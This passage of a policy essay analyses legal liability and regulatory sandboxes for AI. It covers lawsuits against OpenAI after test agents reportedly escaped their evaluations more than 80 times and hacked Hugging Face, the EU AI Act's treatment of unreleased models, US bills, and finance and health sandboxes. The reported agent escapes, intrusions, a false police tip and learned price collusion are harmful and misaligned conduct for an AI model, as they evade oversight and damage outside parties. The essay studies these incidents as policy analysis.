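The California law is easier to use because it requires knowledge, where the federal law requires intention, and because it expressly covers someone who causes a computer to be entered. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the entry "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Willful blindness generally means believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding finding out.

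The timing will therefore matter. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and that OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and restarted the evaluations on 7 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Restarting looks close to willful blindness if OpenAI's staff understood by then that agents had been getting out. If they thought they had fixed an ordinary fault, it looks merely careless, which is not enough under either hacking law.

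European prosecutors would face a similar obstacle. A 2013 EU directive requires member countries to make intentional illegal access to computer systems a crime. It also makes a company liable if poor supervision allowed a person under its authority to commit the offence for the company's benefit. An AI agent is not a person, so even the supervision rule does not clearly apply.

### California's own case

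California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, chose legal theories that avoid most of these problems. His office sued OpenAI on 16 November, also in San Francisco Superior Court. The office did not need to show that it had lost money, because state law lets the attorney general bring such cases for the public.

One of the two theories is deception. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own policies. A court would decide this claim by comparing what OpenAI promised with what it did, without having to decide whether an agent's act counts as OpenAI's. The state could therefore win without settling the main question about learning agents.

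The other theory is public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that endangers a whole community. California courts have applied it to modern industries. In 2017, an appeals court upheld the liability of companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes although they knew it was dangerous, and three companies later settled for $305 million. The state will presumably need to show that OpenAI, too, knew of the hazard. OpenAI can reply that the July attack struck one company, while families all over the state lived with lead paint. The state can answer that the next escape could affect any computer connected to the internet.

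Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, in an environment with known kinds of weakness. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped in the preceding weeks. The difference matters legally, because ignoring the signs would mean OpenAI knew about the danger, while missing them would only be negligent.

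The attorney general's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be

$$80 \times \$2{,}500 = \$200{,}000$$

Such a sum would be very small for OpenAI, but the total could be far larger if the court counted each customer OpenAI misled. The state also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

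OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has found, and that the company has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point may be true, but it is a weak defence against a claim of carelessness. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios even though most of the industry had not adopted them.

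A complaint by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits, published on 12 November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. It too relies on the Unfair Competition Law and asks for a court order instead of damages, and Whitmer is one of the lawyers. In Florida, the attorney general asked a court on 28 September to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, as part of a lawsuit the state began in June.

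All these cases are civil. Section 502 also creates criminal offences, which a prosecutor could use, but they would have to prove someone's knowledge beyond reasonable doubt. None of the three California suits seeks damages for Hugging Face, the company the agents attacked. Even if every plaintiff won, Hugging Face would still have to bring its own claim or negotiate a settlement to be compensated.

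### Europe's dispute over unreleased models

American hacking law applies to anyone who breaks into a computer, whether or not the tool they use is on sale, but it requires proof of intent. The EU AI Act doesn't require proof that anyone intended to hack, but many of its rules depend on whether a developer has put its product on the market.

The European Commission told Soares that developers of the most advanced models must manage each model's serious risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training.

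The Act gives this position some support. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to assess and reduce risks that may come from development, sale or use. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, before or after release. A developer would therefore have the same duties for an experimental version of a model already on the market.

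Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". He regards the Act as product legislation, centred on when a firm markets a product or puts it into service. The Act's wording also supports his view. Article 2(8) excludes the testing of models before release, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

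One way to reconcile the two readings is to apply the duties to a model's whole life, but only if the developer eventually markets it. A developer that released a model would then have to show that it had managed the risks from the beginning of training. If the model never left the company, the developer would have no such duties, however dangerous the model was. The Act's preamble suggests that this gap is limited, because it excuses purely internal use only if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. An agent that entered a health database would probably affect those rights, so the exception would not apply.

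The dispute affects the two models in the July incident differently, because one was public and the other was not. The AI Office has a good case for examining how OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model. Its case for examining the unreleased model is weaker, unless that model came from the same pre-training run as something OpenAI already sold.

A firm that openly tests a system on the public has to follow the Act's rules on real-world testing, but a firm that meant to keep its test isolated and failed can argue that it never ran a real-world test. It would be strange if the second firm had fewer duties.

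### The incident in May

The Commission has already had to apply its position to the May incident involving RubyGems. Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to submit a report the Act required about the incident. If a report was due, the Commission must think the Act covers at least some accidents in testing. But this does not prove that the Act covers every unreleased model, because the report may have been due for a model that OpenAI already sold.

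Punishing the failure to report would be difficult. The duty to report serious incidents was already in force in May, but the AI Office could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August. OpenAI could object to a fine for not reporting before then. The Office would have a better case if OpenAI had still not filed the report after the enforcement powers began.

Those powers include restricting a model's sale in the EU and ordering its recall, but neither does much about a model that nobody can buy. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a developer can also say it has shut down one model and moved to another. He suggests restricting internet access until the developer has dealt with the safety problem. That would have been much more useful in July, and the AI Office could try to require it under its separate power to order developers to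 reduce risks.

Compensation raises the same timing problem, since the EU's Product Liability Directive excuses a manufacturer that never put its product on the market or into service. Gori asks whether a developer should avoid liability by saying "I didn't want this to happen", or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent the agent's escape. The second approach seems fairer to the owners of the computers the agent entered, who had no say in the test or its safeguards.

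The dispute will probably last until the AI Office fines a developer over a test and the developer appeals. The EU's courts could then decide how the exclusion for testing fits with the duty to manage risks from development. The European Parliament and the member countries could settle it sooner by amending Article 2(8) so that it does not cover the most capable models or any test that reaches an outside system.

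### Proposals in Washington

On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI firms to report incidents and repair any harm. Stanciuc reports that the group warned it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators liable for what they build.

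Taken at face value, Bessent's principle makes whoever builds an agent fully responsible for what it does. But he and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, want to rely on existing liability laws, and the federal hacking law does not clearly make developers liable for what their agents do on their own. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers.

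Of the two main proposals in Congress, the bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would adopt a negligence standard, while Representative Trahan's draft would adopt strict liability.

| Response | When a developer would answer | Effect on a case like July's |
|---|---|---|
| White House demand | Whenever its model causes an incident | Reporting and repair, but no new right to sue |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | If it failed to put reasonable limits on the model's ability to hack | A dispute about whether the precautions were reasonable |
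| Trahan draft | If the model causes harm, even if the developer took care | Liability once the victim proves the harm and its cause |

The Hawley-Murphy standard is hard to apply to a hacking test. A developer that wants to know how well its model can hack has to let it try, so removing some safeguards may be reasonable. The court would instead have to look at how well the developer isolated the test and how closely it watched. The bill also focuses on hacking, so it is poorly suited to harm such as the false police tip. Trahan's draft would avoid the dispute over whether the developer took enough care, but it would make the developer pay even if it had contained its test as well as anyone could.

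Either proposal would settle the matter only if it clearly applied before release. Lawmakers may find it hard to define when a model has been released. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July, although OpenAI had only been testing it. Under a statute that covered released models, the case could depend on whether that testing counted as release.

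Other bills focus on prevention. The Stop Rogue AI Act, described in Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, would give a federal standards agency a year to write guidelines for using agents securely, including keeping tamper-proof logs of what they do. The guidelines would be voluntary for most organisations, but courts might use them to judge whether a company had been careful. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI firms to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous.

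Congress has only until January 2027 to pass any of these bills, and Axios notes that AI bills have made little progress this session. California's courts may therefore act sooner. The most useful ruling would decide whether a developer knowingly "causes" an intrusion when it restarts a test from which its agents have already escaped. LASST's case raises that question directly, but the judge could dismiss the case for lack of standing without answering it. Even a clear answer from the trial court would not bind other judges unless an appeals court adopted it.

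## Have regulatory sandboxes worked in finance?

AI developers were acting on their own when they ran the tests that went wrong in 2026. Financial regulators have supervised live trials for a decade, so finance has the longest record of how such trials turn out. Britain's FCA opened a sandbox in 2016, and other countries soon copied it. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) counted 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021.

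Whether regulatory sandboxes have worked depends on the goal, which might be to help firms raise money, to bring products to market, to keep customers from harm or to teach regulators to write better rules. Researchers have studied fundraising far more closely than harm to customers, although harm matters most when an AI agent breaks rules while it learns.

### How the British sandbox works

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* set five conditions. The product must fall within the FCA's remit, be genuinely innovative, benefit consumers and be ready to test, and the firm must need the regulator's support. According to the FCA's guide for applicants, a first check takes 2 to 3 weeks, and a review by a panel of senior officials takes another 8 to 12. A successful firm gets a case officer, agrees a testing plan, runs the test for about six months and submits a final report within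 three months of the test ending.

Joining does not exempt a firm from regulation. A firm that carries out regulated business, such as lending, still needs the FCA's authorisation, but it can get a restricted version that covers only the agreed test. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page lists several other tools:

- The FCA can explain how it would interpret its rules for a particular test.
- It can give an "informal steer", a quick early opinion that the firm follows at its own risk.
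- It can waive or modify one of its own rules if the rule is "overly difficult" for the test, but it cannot waive national or international law.
- It can issue a no-action letter for the length of the test, which leaves the firm's liability to its customers unchanged.

The lender in the earlier example would struggle to get the cap on charges waived, because a rule that a short piece of code can enforce is not too difficult to follow.

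Under the FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters*, each test has its own strict limit on customer numbers, set high enough to produce useful statistics. Ordinary consumers are not supposed to bear the risks. They can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes, and they have access to a national compensation scheme if the firm fails. Sophisticated customers may agree to less compensation.

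The FCA also designs safeguards for individual tests. Its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes tests by firms that sent money abroad by converting it into digital currency. In many of them, the FCA made the firm guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. Another company promised to sell customers' homes within 90 days or lend them 95% of the value, so the FCA made it hold extra capital. Laka, a bicycle insurer that charged customers each month according to the group's claims, capped the premium. The cap worked much like a programmed limit on a lending agent.

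### Who gets in and who finishes

In response to a freedom of information request, the FCA (2026) released figures covering the sandbox since it opened. The FCA admitted firms in fixed groups until 2021 and has since accepted applications all year round.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven fixed groups, 2016 to 2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the last fixed group, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
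| January to December 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The table omits January to March 2024, for which the FCA gave no separate figures. The FCA had accepted just over 200 firms in total by March 2026. Some of the low figures may include applications it had not yet decided on.

In 2025/26, the FCA most often refused firms because they did not need support (59%) or were not doing anything genuinely new (58%), according to its performance statistics page *Theme 4*. The FCA also runs themed groups. For one, it chose four of 20 applicants, including the banking app Revolut, to test stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value (Financial IT's *FCA Selects 4 Firms To Test Stablecoin Innovation In Its Regulatory Sandbox* (2026)). Applications for the newest group, on climate scenarios, closed on 30 November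 2026.

Three-quarters of the firms in the FCA sandbox's first group finished testing. Of the 50 firms the FCA then counted as accepted across the first two groups, nine never began testing, some because they could not find a partner. By April 2019, 47 firms had completed tests and another 63 were testing or preparing to, according to the FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019). The FCA's figures for later years cover applications and acceptances but not completions.

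### Did firms raise more money?

The best-known study is by four economists, three of them at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) used data from 2014 to 2019 and found that British financial technology firms raised about 15% more money after joining the sandbox. In a VoxEU column about the research, *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, they put the increase at about $700,000 over the next two years. The chance of raising money in a given quarter rose from 6.1% to 9.2%.

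A simple comparison of accepted and rejected firms would be misleading, because the FCA picks firms that seem promising and investors may like the same ones. The economists therefore used the fact that firms joined at different times. They compared firms that had just entered with firms that would enter later. In simplified form, the estimate is

$$\text{effect} = (E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}) - (L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}})$$

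Here *E* is the average amount raised by early entrants and *L* is the average raised by later entrants over the same period, before they joined. If the early entrants' average rose from £1 million to £1.4 million while the later entrants' average rose from £1 million to £1.2 million, the estimated effect of the sandbox would be £200,000. The other £200,000 of the early entrants' increase would be expected without it. Both groups eventually satisfied the FCA, so they should be of similar quality. A 2023 revision of the study also compared entrants with similar firms that never joined.

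This method cannot rule out that firms apply just when they are about to raise money. But the results give some support to the economists' view that the sandbox helps investors judge unfamiliar firms and helps firms deal with regulation. The gains were larger for small and young firms, and more of the money came from first-time and foreign investors. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less guidance.

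Hellmann and colleagues were more sceptical. They paired each sandbox company with a fast-growing start-up founded in the same year and industry. The sandbox companies averaged 22 employees, compared with 11 for their matches, and raised money in 17.4% of quarters, compared with 12.8%. But they were already ahead before they joined, when they raised money in 19.6% of quarters. That fell to 16.2% after entry, though the researchers found no significant change once they allowed for other factors. They concluded that the sandbox picked out good companies more than it improved them.

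The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hellmann and colleagues' main estimate was a fall of 1.4 percentage points, but that part of their study had only 38 pairs of companies, so the margin of error is about seven points either way. The rise of 3.1 points that Cornelli and colleagues found is within that margin, but a 50% rise, which would be nearly ten points for companies that started at 19.6%, is not. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* report nevertheless says without qualification that sandbox firms are 50% more likely to raise funding than their peers.

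Hellmann and colleagues also found that when a company joined the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry about six months later, and more of them raised money after a year. This may be because other firms can copy an approach once they know the regulator will accept it.

There is less evidence from other countries. *The Role of Regulatory Sandboxes in FinTech Innovation* (2025) compares case studies from Britain, Singapore and Hungary, and notes that evidence of effectiveness is still limited, particularly in emerging markets. In *Regulatory Sandboxes: One Decade On* (2025), the law professor Hilary Allen cites a favourable study of venture capital by Goo and Heo, but points out that such research measures benefits to the firms and doesn't measure effects on anyone else.

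### Did products reach the market?

About 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first group continued towards a wider launch, and about a third had substantially changed their business model after what they learned. The FCA processed sandbox firms' applications for authorisation about 40% faster than usual, but that figure excludes the weeks of help the firms received before they applied.

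Two years after the first group's tests, 76% of the accepted firms were still active in Britain, compared with 57% of the rejected ones. The gap could be due to chance, since only 24 firms were accepted and 45 rejected, and the FCA had presumably rejected some of the weaker firms. Cornelli and colleagues' revised study also found that joining improved survival. *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox have collapsed* (Chatenay, 2021) cites research by the news site AltFi, which found that 22% of all participants had gone out of business by April 2021, a failure rate that is not bad for start-ups.

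Some obstacles were outside the FCA's control. Banks refused to open accounts for several participants, particularly those using digital currencies, and some of these firms could not run their tests as planned. Cross-border trials were even harder. Allen describes a scheme in which regulators from several countries invited firms to test in more than one country at once. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing.

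Survival and fundraising are poor measures of whether a product obeys the law. A lender whose agent had learned to overcharge borrowers would raise money easily and probably stay in business, so it would count as a success until someone checked its prices.

### Were customers harmed?

In 2017 the FCA reported that every test had followed its standard safeguards. That doesn't show how customers fared, and neither the 2017 report nor the 2019 evaluation gives the number of complaints, the refunds paid, the money customers lost or the rules firms broke.

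The FCA did measure some benefits. One firm sent money to South Africa for 5% to 50% less than the cheapest alternative. HSBC and a start-up called Pariti tested an app with automatic savings rules, and its users saved about 20% more than similar people outside the trial. A regulator could measure harm the same way, by comparing complaints or overcharges among customers inside and outside a trial.

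The FCA reviewed two firms that had developed automated financial advice with help from its Advice Unit, a support service separate from the sandbox. It was mostly satisfied with the advice but found that the firms needed to improve how they applied the rules on disclosing costs and charges. Two firms are too few to establish a pattern, but the review suggests that firms can get help from a regulator and still fall short of its rules.

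Evidence from Canada, where regulators used sandboxes to supervise cryptocurrency trading platforms, is more worrying. Allen summarises research by Doug Sarro, another law professor, who found that regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional markets or had already caused serious public harm. They also kept using the special arrangements long after firms had supposedly left the sandbox. If regulators do the same with learning agents, they may spot an overcharge quickly but miss an unfamiliar strategy, such as the collusion that pricing programs learned in simulations.

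Allen quotes a warning from Cornelli and colleagues that their results do not necessarily mean sandboxes are "unambiguously welfare-enhancing", since a sandbox costs public money and regulators have aims besides helping young firms raise capital.

### Did regulators learn enough to justify the cost?

The sandbox has had some effect on FCA policy. Of the 135 proposals the FCA had accepted by 2019, 52 used distributed ledgers, the shared databases behind cryptocurrencies. The FCA drew on those tests when it wrote guidance on which digital assets it regulates. It also turned some of its informal advice to individual firms into general guidance. It is going further with the stablecoin group, which it is using to test proposed rules before making them final.

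Allen doubts that sandboxes are a good way for regulators to learn. Firms choose whether to apply, so a regulator sees little of those that already comply or those that claim the law does not cover them. A regulator that has picked a firm may also start to want it to succeed and come to see the market as the firm does. Allen calls this "cognitive capture" and thinks it is especially likely when officials depend on a firm to explain complicated technology.

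These concerns apply strongly to AI agents, because an official who cannot inspect an agent's training has to trust the developer's account of why it broke a rule. The FCA could reduce the problem by requiring raw records of the agent's actions as well as a final report.

Sandboxes are also expensive. Allen cites a 2019 survey by the World Bank and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance as evidence that the running costs unpleasantly surprised many countries. In a related report by the Cambridge centre and a United Nations adviser's office, almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources they would need. The report concluded that regulators didn't need a live trial to answer most of the questions that came up in sandbox tests, and that an advisory office might achieve similar results for less.

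This is a strong argument against creating a sandbox just to explain the rules. The argument is weaker for a system that learns from people, because nobody can fully predict from documents what it will learn. But a trial of such a system also needs the most supervision, so an authority that cannot afford enough technical staff probably should not run one.

Allen opposes extending sandboxes to AI, partly because of doubts about the benefits of generative AI. Those doubts have dated quickly, since one of Allen's examples is a model that could not count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Allen's argument about what regulators can learn does not depend on whether the technology is useful, and it has held up better.

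### Sandboxes for AI

In AI Live Testing, one of two schemes the FCA has created specifically for AI, firms try AI systems in real markets with the regulator's support. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms each and began working with the first in October 2025. That group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and covered uses such as financial advice and helping people resolve debts, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* (2026).

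The second group began testing in April 2026. Retail Banker International (2026) lists its eight members as Barclays, Lloyds, UBS, Experian, Aereve, Coadjute, GoCardless and Palindrome. The tests involve real customers, and one use is "agentic payments", in which an AI agent makes payments for someone. The tests are due to finish by the end of the year, and the FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

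The other scheme, the Supercharged Sandbox, gives firms data, AI software and powerful Nvidia computers to develop and test their systems. Despite its name, it is closer to a test environment than a live trial. The FCA received 132 applications for the first group and supported 23 firms. Its *Supercharged Sandbox* page lists 19 more for 2026, including the pension provider Scottish Widows and the charity Money Advice Trust. The FCA warns there that taking part does not mean it has approved a firm's product.

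The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the city's banks, opened a sandbox for generative AI in 2024 with Cyberport, a government-owned technology park. It chose 10 banks with 15 proposed uses for the first group that December, and 20 banks with 27 uses for the second in October 2025. The banks get computing power, and supervisors give them feedback on uses such as detecting fraud and serving customers. Like the Supercharged Sandbox, the scheme mainly helps firms build and check their systems, so it may provide little evidence about violations in live use.

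The FCA has begun to draw lessons from its trials. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice from both AI schemes and from its ordinary supervision. In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out what it expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that offer agents. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) adds that legal obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers.

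The FCA also noted that some agents may need authorisation at the start, while others may evolve after launch in ways that bring them within its rules (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). It is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. An agent that at first only compared loans could come within the rules if it learned that customers liked it to apply for loans on their behalf, even if its maker never released a new version.

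### Learning from customers inside a trial

There is no public report of a participant in the British or Hong Kong AI schemes letting a system keep learning from customers while in use, or of a participant breaking a rule and the regulator's response. The FCA's announcements about AI Live Testing name the firms and describe what they use AI for, but not in enough detail to show whether a system is locked or updates itself.

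In the closest published example, from the original sandbox's first year, a firm tested software that gave advice to people in debt, with an experienced adviser in the room. The adviser checked each recommendation and corrected it if necessary before the customer received it, and the firm could use the corrections to improve the algorithm. In another test, customers received an automated report immediately, but the firm told them not to act on it until a qualified adviser had confirmed the advice was suitable.

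Both arrangements let a firm learn from real cases while protecting customers from its mistakes. The lender could copy the first by having a credit officer check every exploratory offer before it went out. The officer's corrections would teach the agent where the limits were, and no borrower would be overcharged while it learned. However, this would work only for violations a person could recognise in time, and it would be far too slow for an agent that trades or makes payments in seconds.

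If a violation still occurred, the FCA could respond without fining the firm. A firm with restricted authorisation has to apply after the test to have the restrictions lifted, and the FCA could refuse until the firm had fixed the agent and repaid its customers. For a start-up that cannot grow without full authorisation, this may be a stronger incentive than a modest fine.

### What data would settle the question

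Experience with finance sandboxes gives good reason to think that firms will accept limits, human checks and refund guarantees in return for advice and a route to market. It does not show whether supervision reduces violations by learning agents, because nobody has published a count of violations inside or outside a sandbox.

The small size of the trials adds to the difficulty. In the lending example, each offer has a 0.5% chance of being an unlawful experiment. If the FCA limited a trial to 200 offers, the chance of seeing no unlawful offer at all would be

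$$(1 - 0.005)^{200} \approx 0.37$$

The limit would protect borrowers, but more than a third of such trials would end with no violations on record, and the regulator might wrongly conclude that the agent was safe.

A comparison would need many more offers. Suppose supervision halves the rate of unlawful offers, from *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.5% to *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a study would need roughly this many offers in each group:

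$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 9{,}400$$

Even that assumes every offer is independent, but an agent that has learned a bad habit will repeat it, so the study would also need many different agents. A regulator would have to combine results from many trials, perhaps from several countries, which it can do only if every firm records the same things.

The record of each trial should include the number of customers and transactions, how often the agent explored, when it changed, and every violation found. For each violation, it should state whether the agent was exploring or operating normally, what the violation cost the customer, how long it took to discover, and whether the firm paid the money back. Independent checks on a random sample of transactions would be essential, because otherwise a firm that looked harder for violations would appear to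 commit more.

The regulator would also need a fair comparison group. When more firms meet the entry conditions than it can supervise, it could choose among them by lottery and ask those not chosen to keep the same records if they launch by the ordinary route. This would address the selection problem in the funding studies. The FCA received 142 applications last year and accepted 14, but it turned many down for failing its criteria, so a lottery might involve only a few firms at first. A simpler first step would be to report, in its evaluation of AI Live Testing, how many of the systems learned from customers during the trials and how many rules they broke.

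## Have regulatory sandboxes worked in health care?

Health care is a harder test for regulatory sandboxes than finance because injuries, unlike overcharges, often cannot be reversed. Britain, Utah and Singapore have each published documents about a health sandbox, and the FDA has started a related pilot for digital devices.

### Britain's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, created the AI Airlock to learn where its rules fit AI badly. It looked for new devices that could benefit patients and that posed a regulatory problem ready for testing. A place in the scheme did not count as approval, and Citeline's *Pilot Phase For UK MHRA's AI Airlock To Get Underway Post-Summer* described it as "not a route to market".

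The MHRA chose five products for the pilot, but Lenus Health withdrew its software for predicting risk in patients with chronic lung disease. One of the remaining four products suggested treatments and warned of drug interactions, and gave no answer if it lacked enough information, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort*. Another, a Philips system on the MHRA's list of projects, drafts the concluding summary of a radiologist's report.

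Much of the testing consisted of discussion. MHRA's *Exploring AI in healthcare* (2025) describes roundtable workshops where regulators and technology specialists worked through set questions, followed by virtual tests, neither of which requires treating a patient. The timetable was short, and MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) describes the results as a snapshot of work the firms were still doing to validate their products.

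The second phase ran slightly longer, from April 2025 to March 2026. It covered seven technologies, including software that writes clinical notes, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). The MHRA helped frame the questions and advised on methods, but the firms did all the "virtual and real-world testing" themselves, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. Real-world testing can mean running a product in a hospital without acting on its output, so the phrase does not show that any patient's treatment depended on one of these products.

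The Airlock found that, without guardrails, some devices began to do things their makers had not designed them to do. This bears directly on liability because regulators approve a device for a stated purpose. A note-taking system that started to recommend treatment could therefore become an unapproved device without any retraining. The Airlock also found that the limits in predetermined change control plans, which let a maker clear future updates in advance, should reflect what matters clinically.

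These findings went to a national commission on AI in health care, which published its recommendations in September 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan*, reports that the commission wants provisional "L-plate" authorisations, named after the sign on a British learner driver's car. A maker would have to prove that its device was safe in real use before getting full approval. Unless legislators decide otherwise, a provisional authorisation should not lower the standard of care a maker owes, just as Mrs Weston's inexperience did not lower hers.

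The government accepted all 44 recommendations, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). In October the MHRA opened applications for a third phase of the Airlock, which covers how devices are monitored after they go on sale. That phase is the most relevant to systems that keep changing.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

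Utah's best-known trial does affect patients' treatment. Since January 2026, an AI system made by Doctronic has processed requests to renew prescriptions. The trial's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 even though it is titled a draft.

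A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It then either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The list of 191 permitted drugs includes blood thinners and antidepressants as well as vitamins.

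The agreement sets three stages of human review:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

In return, the state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. It also relaxed some duties of online health providers, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

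The division also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised. This is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, since it protects the named human. The protection may matter mostly in the later stages, because a doctor who personally reviews a renewal is more than the named prescriber.

Injured patients keep all their legal claims, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the state office and the licensing division that arise from its work. Doctronic also has a malpractice policy that expressly covers the AI system, company officials told Medical Economics (2026). But insurance pays only when someone is liable. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company behind such a system is liable for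 its mistakes as a prescribing doctor would be. The state later told its medical board that changes to the pilot included new terms to clarify liability, according to the slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*.

Doctronic could lose its protection from enforcement if it departs from the review stages in its agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second stage, but the agreement calls for a review of every case. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, but without an amendment, a 10% sample would breach the agreement.

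### What the agreement rates measure

Utah published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

Applied to 1,000 requests, these rates give:

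| System's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| Refer to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 thought it too cautious |

In the first stage, a doctor can stop those 65 renewals, but in the second, the pharmacy may dispense the drug before anyone asks for the missing test.

Utah also reported a higher figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. The second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the score. A fairer test would also send a second doctor some of the 655 renewals the first doctor approved. Even by Utah's higher figure, neither doctor approved about 22 of the 720 renewals.

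State officials say the reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is sensible because doctors often differ over the same patient, but the reviewers worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

The evidence from before the launch was less relevant. Utah officials relied partly on a comparison of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the system's treatment plans matched the doctors' 99.2% of the time, but its top diagnosis matched only 81% of the time. Urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months. Two Doctronic founders also co-wrote the study.

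In a spring update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disagreements it reported as "minor-to-moderate" at most. This evidence is reassuring but limited. If none of the first 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. And because a doctor checked every renewal, the absence of harm may reflect the doctors' checks as much as the software's performance.

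### Doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. It also argued that doctors must reassess patients when renewing prescriptions. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, made the same point in May. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

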